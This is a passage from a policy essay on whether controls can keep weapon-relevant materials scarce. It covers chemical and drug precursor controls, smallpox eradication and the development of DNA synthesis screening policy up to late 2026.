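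The Australia Group's *Background Paper* concludes that licensing has made chemical weapons more expensive by cutting off some sources and forcing some countries to use less efficient production methods. In other cases, the extra cost may have deterred a government altogether. But the paper accepts that export licences cannot be a complete barrier in the longer term. The group is judging its own work, and the paper gives no figures or names to support its conclusions. Iraq was still using chemical weapons in 1988, four years after the first controls.

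### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

Drug precursor controls are meant to make production more expensive. If drug makers have to pay more for their chemicals or search longer for them, the price of the drug should rise and people should use less of it. Researchers have had the most opportunities to test this with methamphetamine, a synthetic stimulant.

In mid-1995 the US government closed down a major supplier of methamphetamine precursors. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and admissions for drug treatment by 35 per cent. Methamphetamine use among people the police arrested fell by 55 per cent. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

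The effects were large but brief. *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, a research review by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), reports that the price recovered within four months. Purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests were close to their old levels within 18 months.

The size of the initial drop therefore gives an inflated idea of the benefit. If admissions fall by half at once and then recover steadily over 18 months, the average reduction is 25 per cent, and the total saving is

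0.25 × 18 = 4.5 months of normal admissions.

That is a lot of people who did not go to hospital, but it is not a permanent halving.

In *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (2003), the drug-policy researchers Reuter and Caulkins had made the same point about an earlier study of American precursor laws. They also wanted to know what burdens the laws imposed, such as paperwork for companies and fewer medicines for patients, but nobody had compared these with the benefits. If the burdens continue for years while drug makers adapt within months, a successful law may eventually do more harm than good.

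Reuter and Caulkins found that most other evidence for 1995 supported the fall in hospital admissions. Emergency-room cases involving methamphetamine fell by 31 per cent nationally, while cases involving other drugs rose by 6 per cent. In San Diego, the share of arrested men who tested positive for methamphetamine fell from 41 per cent in 1994 to 29 per cent in 1996. However, the national price series they used showed no increase in 1995, probably because a four-month spike hardly shows in quarterly averages.

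The evidence was weaker for a broader US law that took effect in 1989. Emergency-room cases involving methamphetamine fell by 40 per cent in the following year, but cases involving other drugs fell by 25 per cent. Marijuana cases fell too, although marijuana needs no precursors. Some of the drop that researchers credited to the precursor law may therefore have been part of a broader decline in drug emergencies. One possible cause of that decline is the all-out attack on the cocaine trade that the Colombian and American governments launched after traffickers murdered Colombia's leading presidential candidate in August 1989.

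### What works and what fails

Giommoni and colleagues found 26 studies that met their standards and together evaluated 37 measures. They judged 14 effective and 23 ineffective. Effects lasted from a few months to at least seven years.

| Measure | Drug | Effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law on wholesale chemical sales, 1989 | Heroin | Price up 93 per cent, purity down 40 per cent | 2 to 5 years |
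| The same law | Cocaine | Price up 36 per cent, purity down 4 per cent | 1 to 2 years |
| Closure of a US supplier, 1995 | Methamphetamine | Price tripled, hospital admissions halved | 4 months for price, up to 18 for most other effects |
| US control of one more chemical, 2006 | Cocaine | Price doubled, use in the past year down 32 per cent | Little recovery after 5 to 8 years |
| Closure of a Mexican company, 2007 | Methamphetamine | Treatment admissions in Mexico down 56 per cent | Until 2008 |

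The successful measures took away an ingredient that producers could not easily do without. Both company closures worked, as did five of the ten measures aimed at wholesale trade, but only seven of the 25 aimed at retail sales. Controls on heroin and cocaine chemicals tended to work for longer than those on methamphetamine chemicals. Giommoni and colleagues think this is because makers of heroin and cocaine have fewer alternative chemicals and cannot move production as easily.

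They trace the failures to three causes. One is that some laws restricted chemicals that drug makers were not using. In 2005, for example, the United States restricted mixtures containing a chemical used to make heroin, but heroin makers were using the pure chemical, and the market did not react. The rule may still have been worthwhile, because it blocked a substitute before heroin makers needed one.

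Other laws affected only small producers. Many American states limited pharmacy sales of cold medicines that people were turning into methamphetamine at home. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimates that these limits cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories operating in a state by 36 per cent. But the price of the drug and the amount people used hardly changed, because large producers did not get their ingredients from local pharmacies.

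In the remaining failures, suppliers found new sources or new routes. One study in the review calculated that state controls raised the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States by 114 to 190 per cent. Mexican producers then increased their exports, which offset 62 to 83 per cent of the expected price rise. After the Czech Republic restricted precursors in 2009, traffickers bought them in neighbouring countries. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) found no fall in arrests or poisonings, but more involvement of organised crime.

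The count of 14 successes out of 37 is only a rough guide to how often precursor controls work. Twenty of the studies are from the United States, and 23 are about methamphetamine. James Cunningham, a researcher at the University of Arizona, led eleven of the studies, so the results are not fully independent. The review also counts the 1995 closure and a federal law that took effect that August as separate successes, although they came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

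The finding of a long-lasting effect on cocaine also needs confirmation. Countries all over the world get their cocaine from South America, so a shortage of a vital chemical there should have affected Europe as well as the United States. Giommoni and colleagues point out that nobody has yet checked whether it did.

None of the studies examined enforcement in any depth, so it is unclear how much of the effect depends on inspections and prosecutions and how much comes from simply having a law, which most companies obey without being inspected or prosecuted. This is an important gap for the removed-enforcement test, because the effect of simply having a law might last for a while after enforcement stopped.

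### The fentanyl shortage of 2023

The review found no suitable studies of fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind most American overdose deaths in recent years. Drug makers in Mexico produce most of the American supply from chemicals made in China. After years of increases, deaths suddenly began to fall in mid-2023. American deaths from all drug overdoses fell from a peak of 111,000 in a 12-month period to 73,000 in the 12 months to September 2025, according to *What Drove Down America's Fentanyl Deaths?* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs. Deaths involving fentanyl fell by nearly half.

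*Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) argues that a shortage of the drug explains much of the fall in deaths, and that Chinese government action may have caused the shortage. The evidence is indirect. Fentanyl became weaker, police seized less of it, and Reddit users wrote more often about a "drought". Deaths in Canada fell at about the same time. Canada has very different drug policies and makes much of its own fentanyl, but both countries' supplies are made with precursors from China.

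The researchers include Reuter and Caulkins, who had both been cautious about the earlier precursor laws. Even so, the group cannot rule out other causes. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* mentions the possibility that many of the people at highest risk had already died. That could explain some of the decline in overdoses, but it does not explain well why the drugs became weaker.

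The decline has also lasted longer than earlier experience suggested. According to the University of Maryland's *New Study Finds Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Linked to Recent Drop*, fentanyl producers still have access to other chemicals and methods. Partnership to End Addiction, an American charity, notes that the researchers cannot explain why the effect has not worn off. If Chinese controls are responsible, they may have worked better than most because so much of the supply came from one country. The Czech law failed partly because buyers could still use suppliers across the border.

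A United Nations warning system helps countries spot suspicious shipments of these chemicals. Before exporting a controlled precursor, a country notifies the importing country, which can check the buyer and object. Mishra reports in *UN drug alert stops shipment* that more than 190 countries and territories used the system in 2025 to monitor over 34,000 planned shipments. In March that year it stopped three tonnes of a fentanyl precursor, enough for between 700 million and 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses. Traffickers know that the system works best for chemicals on the international lists.

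### Substitution and the race to list chemicals

When a law controls a named chemical, drug makers have a reason to switch to a different one. An enrichment facility can't switch to another material, because uranium-235 can only be extracted from uranium. Midgette and Reuter (2024) list the wide range of substitute precursors among the reasons synthetic drugs are harder to police than plant-based drugs.

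The International Narcotics Control Board's *Precursors* (2025) shows how common substitution has become. The board, which monitors the UN drug treaties, runs a platform where governments share reports of seizures and other incidents. In the 2024 reporting year, they reported more than 500 incidents involving 147 chemicals, less than 15 per cent of which were under international control.

This figure is partly a sign of success, because if controls make the listed chemicals hard to get, traffickers will turn to others, and the share of listed chemicals in reported incidents will fall. The figure also counts kinds of chemical rather than tonnes, so a substance that turned up once counts as much as one that turned up fifty times. But it shows that the international list now covers only a small part of what traffickers use.

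Some of the new chemicals are *designer precursors*, which criminals make to avoid the lists and which have no known lawful use outside research. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025), they made up about 90 per cent of the 142.5 tonnes of key precursors that EU authorities seized in 2023. The EU can easily take a year to list a single new chemical, and criminals can design another in less time.

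The Commission's seizure records show the cycle. In late 2013 the EU listed a designer precursor of amphetamine, and seizures of it dropped sharply. By 2018 traffickers were using a second, related chemical, and they moved to a third before the EU listed the second and third in 2020. Seizures of those two then fell as well, while traffickers prepared the next set. Each listing made the chemicals it covered scarce, but drug makers did not need any particular one.

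The United States, Canada, Mexico, Argentina and China have responded by listing whole families of related chemicals, including some that nobody has yet misused. In March 2024 the UN drugs commission added several relatives of controlled precursors to its list, although most had never turned up in a seizure.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar change. The new law would replace two existing regulations and adapt more easily to changes in the drug market (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Parliament and the member states were still negotiating it in November 2026, according to BILL's online tracker, *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors*. Meanwhile the EU has continued to list chemicals one at a time. Its drugs agency assessed nine in 2025, and controls on them began on 18 September 2026 (EUDA, 2026).

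Broader lists make substitution harder, but they risk restricting more lawful trade. Companies in the EU lawfully use 10.6 million tonnes of drug precursors a year. The seizures and thefts that member states reported for 2023 involved 541 tonnes, about one twenty-thousandth as much. Family lists are easiest to justify for designer precursors, which hardly any honest company wants to buy.

The Chemical Weapons Convention already has both remedies that drug regulators are now adopting or considering. Its schedules list families of chemicals, and its ban based on purpose covers all others, so redesigning a chemical weapon cannot make it legal. EU drug law has a limited equivalent of this ban, a "catch-all clause" that lets member states make rules against suspicious trade in unlisted chemicals. The Commission found that the clause had not been a success. Few countries had made such rules, and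 officials struggled to find enough evidence to intervene when a chemical was unlisted.

Chemical weapons inspectors and customs officers face much the same problem. A court can use a ban on certain purposes to decide what is illegal, but the ban doesn't help a customs officer choose which of ten thousand drums to open.

### How far the comparison with weapons goes

Drug makers have a mass market. The European Commission puts retail sales of illegal drugs in the EU at €31 billion, and that income pays for chemists, bribes and replacement shipments. If police seize one batch, a producer can try again the next week, and whoever finds a new source of chemicals can sell the knowledge to others. People who want to poison a crowd have no customers or steady income, and few of them get a second attempt. There is no good data on how many try or how skilled they are, but few cases outside governments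 are known, and most of those failed.

In the drug evidence, the closest parallel to a would-be poisoner is probably the home producer of methamphetamine. Pharmacy limits closed many small laboratories but were a disappointment as drug policy, because Mexican producers replaced the lost supply. A would-be poisoner who cannot get an ingredient has no large industry to supply the finished product, so a control that failed against methamphetamine might work against chemical weapons.

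The parallel probably exaggerates the benefit, however. Some home producers may have stopped because buying the drug had become easier than making it, and a poisoner does not have that option. A poisoner who cannot get the chemical may also turn to a different weapon, such as a gun or a bomb, so successful chemical control may not protect the victims.

Delay is worth more against a plot than against a market. Demand for drugs is still there after 18 months, whereas a plotter may by then have lost interest, quarrelled with accomplices or attracted the attention of the police. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance of this in any month. The chance that the plot is still going after 18 months is then

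0.95¹⁸ = 0.40

so a delay that a drug market would barely remember would end 60 per cent of plots.

On the other hand, a single failure matters much more. A drug law that reduced supply by 95 per cent would be the greatest success in the history of drug control. If controls stopped 95 per cent of attempts to make a chemical weapon, the chance of stopping all of 20 separate attempts would be

0.95²⁰ = 0.36

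which leaves a 64 per cent chance that at least one gets through. Quantity makes this worse. The Commission estimates that European users of amphetamine-type drugs consumed 101.2 tonnes in 2022, and that making this much takes roughly 200 to 380 tonnes of key precursors. Controls can therefore hurt the drug trade even if they miss many small purchases. A poisoner needs far less, and one small purchase that escapes notice may be enough.

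Governments that want chemical weapons resemble drug traffickers more than lone poisoners, because they have money, chemists and time, and they can try again. The record of drug control suggests they will adapt to restrictions within months or years, which fits the Australia Group's own view of what licences can do. Controls may even give capable groups a larger share of production, as seems to have happened in the Czech Republic.

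The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had more resources than a lone poisoner but fewer than a government. It had money, trained chemists and its own companies to buy supplies, and it built a plant to make the nerve agent sarin. In March 1995 its members released sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Police had found traces of sarin near the sect's compound months earlier, but the Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force and Japan had no law against making sarin, so its manufacture alone could not justify a raid. The Japanese parliament passed a law against it within weeks of the attack.

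## Can anything needed to make a pathogen be kept scarce?

In 1993, two years before the sarin attack, Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria in Tokyo, and nobody fell ill. The sect had money and trained scientists, but Chyba and Greninger (2004) explain in *Biotechnology and Bioterrorism* that it had obtained the wrong strain, a vaccine strain that rarely kills, and had not learned to disperse it effectively.

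A *pathogen* is a bacterium, virus or other agent that causes disease. Making one doesn't depend on any single material the way building a nuclear weapon depends on fissile material. Everyone who builds a nuclear weapon has to make or steal fissile material, and governments have built their controls around that fact.

### Material that copies itself

Inspectors can keep accounts of uranium because it does not grow. A bacterial culture that doubles twenty times, by contrast, has grown by a factor of

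2²⁰ = 1,048,576

so the size of a sample is almost no guide to how much its owner could have later. A laboratory can count its vials in January and December, find the same number, and still not know whether somebody has grown a copy elsewhere. The IAEA's thresholds for uranium and plutonium have no counterpart for a microbe.

Governments could not buy up the raw materials either. Organisms consist mostly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and the food industry uses many of the same nutrients as microbiologists. Many pathogens also live in the wild. Anthrax bacteria survive in soil on several continents and kill livestock, rodents carry plague in parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas, and wild birds carry influenza. The Acheson–Lilienthal board had contrasted uranium with common materials such as "clay or iron", and pathogens are much closer to those materials in availability.

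Strains of the same species can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, as Aum Shinrikyo discovered. This makes culture collections, which keep identified strains and supply them to researchers, somewhat important. When the law hardly restricted pathogens, these collections supplied them to dangerous buyers. In the 1980s Iraq bought strains for its weapons programme from an American collection, with export licences from the US government. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria and received them by post. Prosecutors had to charge him with fraud, because owning the bacteria was not a crime.

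The next year, Congress ordered controls on transfers of dangerous pathogens, and after the anthrax letters of 2001 it ordered controls on possession. Anyone in the United States who wants to hold, use or transfer a listed pathogen now needs the government's permission. The scarcity of identified strains is therefore mainly legal and fairly recent. Without these rules, a collection could fill an order within days, as one did for Harris.

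### Nuclear and biological bottlenecks

Chyba compared nuclear and biological weapons programmes. Unless a country steals its fissile material, it has to convert and enrich uranium, or make plutonium in a reactor and then separate it. Each step needs a recognisable plant, so the IAEA can concentrate its inspectors on a limited number of sites. A biological programme can use facilities that are hard to tell apart from those of a vaccine maker or a university, and much of the work fits into ordinary rooms.

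| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Essential material | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | An organism or virus, or a toxin made by one |
| Main sources | Enrichment plants and reactors | Nature, patients, laboratories |
| After a small theft | The thief has only what was taken | The thief may be able to grow more |
| Lawful users of similar equipment | Power companies and research centres | Hospitals, universities, food and drug companies |
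| Routine international inspection | By the IAEA | None |

Governments have tried to fill the empty place in the last row. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons but has no inspectors. Governments negotiated for six years over a protocol to check compliance, until the United States withdrew from the talks in July 2001 and declared the treaty inherently unverifiable. Chyba thinks inspections could still be useful against large production programmes, though not against genetic engineering in a small laboratory.

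Chyba and Greninger found the record of nuclear control encouraging, but they doubted that anyone could repeat it in biology. President Kennedy had feared there would be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but in 2004 there were only eight or nine. Even centrifuges were still out of reach for groups without state backing. In biology, they expected ever smaller groups to acquire destructive power, because medicine and farming were driving biotechnology forward and no government would give up the benefits. They concluded that civilisation would have to cope with its biological future more than shape it.

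The comparison is most convincing for small groups. Kemp's study of centrifuge programmes suggests that most states could overcome the nuclear bottleneck if they wanted to, so the two technologies differ less for governments. Chyba's exception for theft also matters, given the 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium in the world, although a stolen supply would eventually run out.

Restricting pathogens also does much more harm than restricting highly enriched uranium. Producers of medical isotopes could switch to low-enriched uranium at a modest cost, but researchers cannot develop a vaccine without working on the disease or something very like it. When Chyba was writing, infectious diseases killed about 14 million people a year, mostly in poor countries, while the anthrax letters had killed five. An African meeting in 2005 issued the Kampala Compact, which called it "illegitimate" to address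 biological weapons without also addressing infectious disease.

### Skill, production and motive

The usual reply to Chyba's comparison is that an organism is far from a weapon. Chyba largely accepts this and says it is challenging to turn a laboratory culture into something an attacker could spread. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons after signing the 1972 treaty. That figure exaggerates the minimum effort, because the Soviet government wanted many different agents and the capacity to use them in a world war. But it suggests that a good supply of germs was not enough, and that the hard part was production and development.

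Much of the difficulty lies in *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily write down. Chyba expected it to matter less as companies turned laboratory procedures into kits and automatic machines. At a ten-week programme in 2004, undergraduates with very little training did what one senior observer called world-class work. But they had expert teachers and used standard parts for lawful projects. Someone working in secret, who may be killed by a mistake, has to solve unfamiliar problems without asking colleagues for help.

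The anthrax letters fit the view that skill is a barrier. The FBI closed its investigation in 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at a US Army laboratory, had sent the letters alone. Ivins had died in 2008 without standing trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the worst biological attack of recent decades was carried out by an expert who was legally allowed to handle anthrax, and restrictions on supply do little to stop such a person.

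Motive has mattered more than supply in whether governments build biological weapons. The United States spent more than 25 years developing them and had a working arsenal when President Nixon renounced them in November 1969. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had argued that a country with nuclear weapons gained little from biological ones, and that perfecting a cheap weapon would mainly help poorer enemies. Britain had already abandoned its own programme. Nearly 190 countries now belong to the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, and dozens of them have drug or vaccine industries that could support a weapons programme. Kemp found that motive also mattered more than supply with centrifuges.

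The Soviet government drew the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. It signed the treaty, which had no inspectors, and then secretly expanded its programme. A restraint based on motive can end when a single government changes its mind, and outsiders may not learn of it for years. American intelligence agencies now state that some countries have active offensive programmes, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026).

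Motive is harder to judge in small groups. Chyba's list of modern attacks contains only the anthrax letters, Aum Shinrikyo's failures, and the 1984 food poisonings in Oregon by followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, which killed nobody. Al-Qaeda recruited at least one trained microbiologist, but its programme seems to have been more an ambition than a capability. These cases are too few to show whether most violent groups are unable to make biological weapons or do not want them. Chyba recommends studying this question directly. George Kennan's 1947 article on the Soviet Union, which shaped American policy for decades, was almost entirely about Soviet motives and hardly mentioned capabilities.

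### Smallpox and eradication

People have made one human pathogen, the smallpox virus, extremely scarce by wiping out the disease it causes. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign against it in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The campaign cost roughly $300 million.

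The smallpox virus was common until health workers made it rare, so it was not naturally scarce in the ordinary sense. Its biology made eradication easier. It infects only people, so it had no refuge in animals. Its rash made cases easy to find, and one vaccination gave lasting protection. Few other pathogens have all these weaknesses. Anthrax spores persist in soil and influenza viruses circulate in wild birds, where vaccination cannot eliminate them.

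Eradication left the virus in laboratory freezers. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, caught smallpox in a building that housed a smallpox laboratory, and died. Under pressure from the WHO, laboratories around the world then destroyed their samples or handed them over, until only two official collections remained, now at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the Vector institute in Siberia. Chyba and Greninger add "at least officially", and cite several reports that the Soviet programme had turned smallpox into a weapon. In 2014 workers clearing a storeroom near Washington found forgotten vials of the virus from the 1950s.

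Governments have argued since the 1980s about destroying the two collections. Supporters of destruction want to remove the risk of another escape and make any later possession a clear crime. Opponents want to keep the virus for research on vaccines and drugs, in case someone has a hidden stock. The World Health Assembly has repeatedly postponed the decision.

The debate rested on the assumption that once the last vial was gone, the virus would be too. In 2002, researchers at the State University of New York reported that they had synthesized live poliovirus without starting from any natural virus. One of them told the New York Times that the work was meant as a warning. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) explains that the result did not surprise specialists but changed the policy debate. Other teams recreated the 1918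 influenza virus in 2005 and published the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in 2018. Chyba and Greninger note that a virus's extinction is not necessarily permanent.

They also judged smallpox a fundamentally greater challenge than polio. In December 2004, before anyone could meet that challenge, the US Congress made it a crime to acquire, engineer or synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation, with a penalty of 25 years to life in prison. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the related virus in the smallpox vaccine, and in 2006 a federal advisory board recommended repealing the law.

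Experts advising the WHO concluded in 2015 that the risk of smallpox returning could never be fully eliminated because of synthetic biology. Guarding the two collections of the virus is still worthwhile, since theft would be far easier than synthesis, but destroying them would no longer guarantee that the virus was gone. The danger from an outbreak has also grown, because most countries stopped routine vaccination by about 1980 and most people alive today have no immunity.

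If controls ended, many trained biologists could probably soon obtain a typical pathogen, but smallpox is an exception. Only two places are known to hold the virus, and synthesizing it would take rare expertise, though that second barrier weakens as skills spread. Polio is becoming scarce too. Eradication has eliminated two of the three wild types, and governments are now asking laboratories to destroy or secure samples that were once routine.

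### How synthesis screening began

Making a virus from its genetic code takes DNA or RNA, together known as *nucleic acids*. Most researchers order synthetic DNA from a company, which receives the sequence they want and posts them the molecule. Laboratories can also make their own with machines called *benchtop synthesisers*.

Synthesis screening restricts the sale of made-to-order genetic material, but not the ingredients used to make it. A company's software compares each order with *sequences of concern*, stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, an employee reviews the order and checks who the customer is and what the material is for. The company can then fill the order, refuse it or report it to the police. A university laboratory with permission to study a dangerous virus can still get the material it needs.

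Companies began screening DNA orders voluntarily. Blue Heron Biotech, an American firm, was among the first, and after the attacks of 2001 it agreed to test a screening program. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed screening all orders, licensing DNA synthesizers and setting up a clearing house to investigate matches. In 2006 a Guardian reporter bought a short fragment of smallpox DNA, which scientists had helped choose so that it would pose little hazard. The story embarrassed the industry, and that summer seven companies formed a consortium to agree on common practices.

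Epstein and colleagues describe a 2009 disagreement that still affects DNA screening. Several German companies wanted a human expert to examine suspicious DNA orders. Two large manufacturers proposed a faster and cheaper automatic check against a continually updated list, without the expert. Critics thought it would miss too much, and its supporters dropped it within months. But the falling price of DNA left less money to pay experts. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* points out that a company that checks its orders thoroughly pays the whole cost, while everyone benefits. Price competition therefore tends to put careful companies at a disadvantage.

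Later that year five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which remains the industry's main body for screening. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023. In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy went further with its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screened. The rule had barely started to apply when President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, due within 90 days. The deadline passed in August without a replacement. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* criticised this delay for leaving companies unsure which standards applied.

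### The American policy of November 2026

The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It takes full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research, directly or through another grant holder, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers".

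To qualify, a supplier must submit orders to a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also confirm who its customers are, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that the health and agriculture departments will publish the list of approved suppliers.

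The 2024 framework relied mainly on companies' own statements that they complied. Under the new policy, NIST writes the standards, maintains the list of sequences of concern and tests both the screening services and the suppliers. The framework covered the sale of benchtop machines, whereas the new policy requires the machines themselves to block any job that a verified service hasn't approved. Without this requirement, someone with a benchtop machine could make a sequence without sending an order to a company that could check it.

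Penalties fall on the buyer. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, its main law against fraud by people it pays. A university that depends on federal grants therefore has a strong reason to supervise its laboratories' purchases, even without inspections.

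The same design limits the policy's reach, because privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are exempt. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The share of risk outside the policy may differ, because someone planning an attack is unlikely to apply for a grant. Protection from such a person depends on whether the supplier screens every customer. A supplier with many university customers may well do so, but the policy only encourages it. NTI also notes that a future president can revise the policy and that NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding".

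### Bills, foreign rules and the open letter

Congress could extend screening to the whole American market. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill that would require private companies to screen. The House of Representatives has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. Each bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

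NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. Under NTI's version, every supplier, reseller and machine maker would have to screen orders and customers, regardless of who paid for the research. The Department of Commerce would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years.

On 3 June 2026 a large group of public figures published an open letter supporting such a law, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped to organise it. According to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), the signatories included life-science researchers, national security experts and former White House officials. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) also lists Nobel laureates and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic,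 Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA signed as well. Wormuth, the president of NTI and a former Secretary of the Army, called mandatory screening practical and effective, and said it was urgent partly because AI is gaining laboratory know-how.

Industries rarely ask for regulation, but these companies have a commercial reason to. Many already pay for screening, and a law would impose the same cost on competitors that do not. Large firms can also absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. Mehta and Hopkins support a mandate but warn that it could entrench the dominant companies. They suggest public standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that small suppliers would not have to build their own systems.

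They also review the rules abroad:

| | Measure | Force |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance for suppliers and users, October 2024 | Voluntary |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, December 2025 | Would bind every company that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids in the EU |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Would require screening, but has stalled |

The European proposal has the heaviest penalties, up to 5 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. New Zealand's bill ran into trouble over its rules on genetically modified organisms, which have little to do with screening.

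American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins think an American law covering the whole market could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders worldwide, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet American standards. A similar effect already exists on a smaller scale. Some large markets have no national screening rules, but China's BGI, one of the biggest suppliers, has joined the international consortium and attests that it follows the consortium's standards.

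### Is DNA supply a good place to put a control?

Supporters of screening think that synthesis is an unusually good control point because it is where information turns into material. Anyone can copy a genetic sequence as a computer file, and no government can recall it, but someone still has to make the molecule. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written by staff at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, calls synthesis an outstanding chokepoint. Most customers also order nothing dangerous and would hardly notice screening, whereas licensing ordinary laboratory chemicals or equipment would burden every biologist.

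DNA has another advantage over drug precursors as a target for the law. A drug maker who cannot get one chemical may be able to use another, but making a particular virus requires its genetic code or something close to it, and regulators can describe that code in advance. This works less well for sequences unlike any on a list, so Mehta and Hopkins warn that policies based only on lists may soon be out of date.

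*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 700 known providers of synthetic DNA worldwide. Only a small fraction have screening that outsiders can identify, though others may screen without advertising it. Seven hundred is few compared with the thousands of firms that handle chemical precursors. But the chokepoint is much wider than for uranium enrichment, which has plants in fourteen countries, or for AI chips, most of which come from one company.

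Monrad and colleagues have set goals for 2030 that allow for this. They want more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. If the second goal is applied to companies that screen, meeting both would mean that

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

or 72 per cent of companies would recognise a dangerous order. They would like it to be hard for an ill-intentioned buyer to know which companies those are, and for lawful customers to go on getting DNA cheaply and with little delay. The goals amount to a strong deterrent and a fairly high chance of detection. They fall well short of making the material unobtainable.

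Critics mostly think screening is worth having but its supporters expect too much of it. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, summarises interviews from the journal Science with three American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomes the policy and says it will make misuse harder, but objects that it covers only federally funded researchers and leaves important wording vague. He also expects it to create a great deal of work for universities' biosafety officers. Tests have also shown that existing screening misses some of what it should catch.

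Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the new rules apply to benchtop synthesisers that manufacturers sell from now on, not to those already in laboratories. The government encourages trade-ins and buy-backs of older machines but does not require them. Export controls on uranium centrifuges had a comparable weakness, since they could not recall a design that had already left the country. But synthesisers wear out and need supplies and servicing, so this gap should shrink over the years if manufacturers keep to the new standard.

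Gronvall's other objections are more lasting. American rules do not apply to a sale between two foreign countries. People can also get dangerous organisms without synthesis, by finding them in nature, taking them from laboratories or altering existing ones. Screening is most valuable for pathogens that are hard to get in any other way, above all smallpox and other viruses that no longer circulate. For a pathogen that is common in the wild, even perfect screening would block only one of several ways to get it. Gronvall therefore sees screening as one tool among many and would put more money into vaccines and hospitals.

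In 2004, Chyba and Greninger called it the "silver bullet fallacy" to reject a measure merely because it does not solve the whole problem, and argued for a web of partial measures instead. Their argument is sound as long as the safety each measure adds outweighs the money spent and the research lost. Screening DNA orders probably meets that condition, since it is cheap for most customers, but nobody has evidence like the price and hospital records that researchers used to judge drug precursor laws. Attempts to misuse synthetic DNA are too rare to show whether screening works, and would-be attackers who give up do not appear in the statistics.

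For more than a decade, major suppliers screened orders though no law required it, because they feared for their reputations and hoped to show that heavier regulation was unnecessary. If governments dropped every rule, some of those companies would probably keep screening, at least for a while. Other suppliers have never screened, and they could fill an order the week the rules ended.

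## What could wear down each kind of barrier over the long term?

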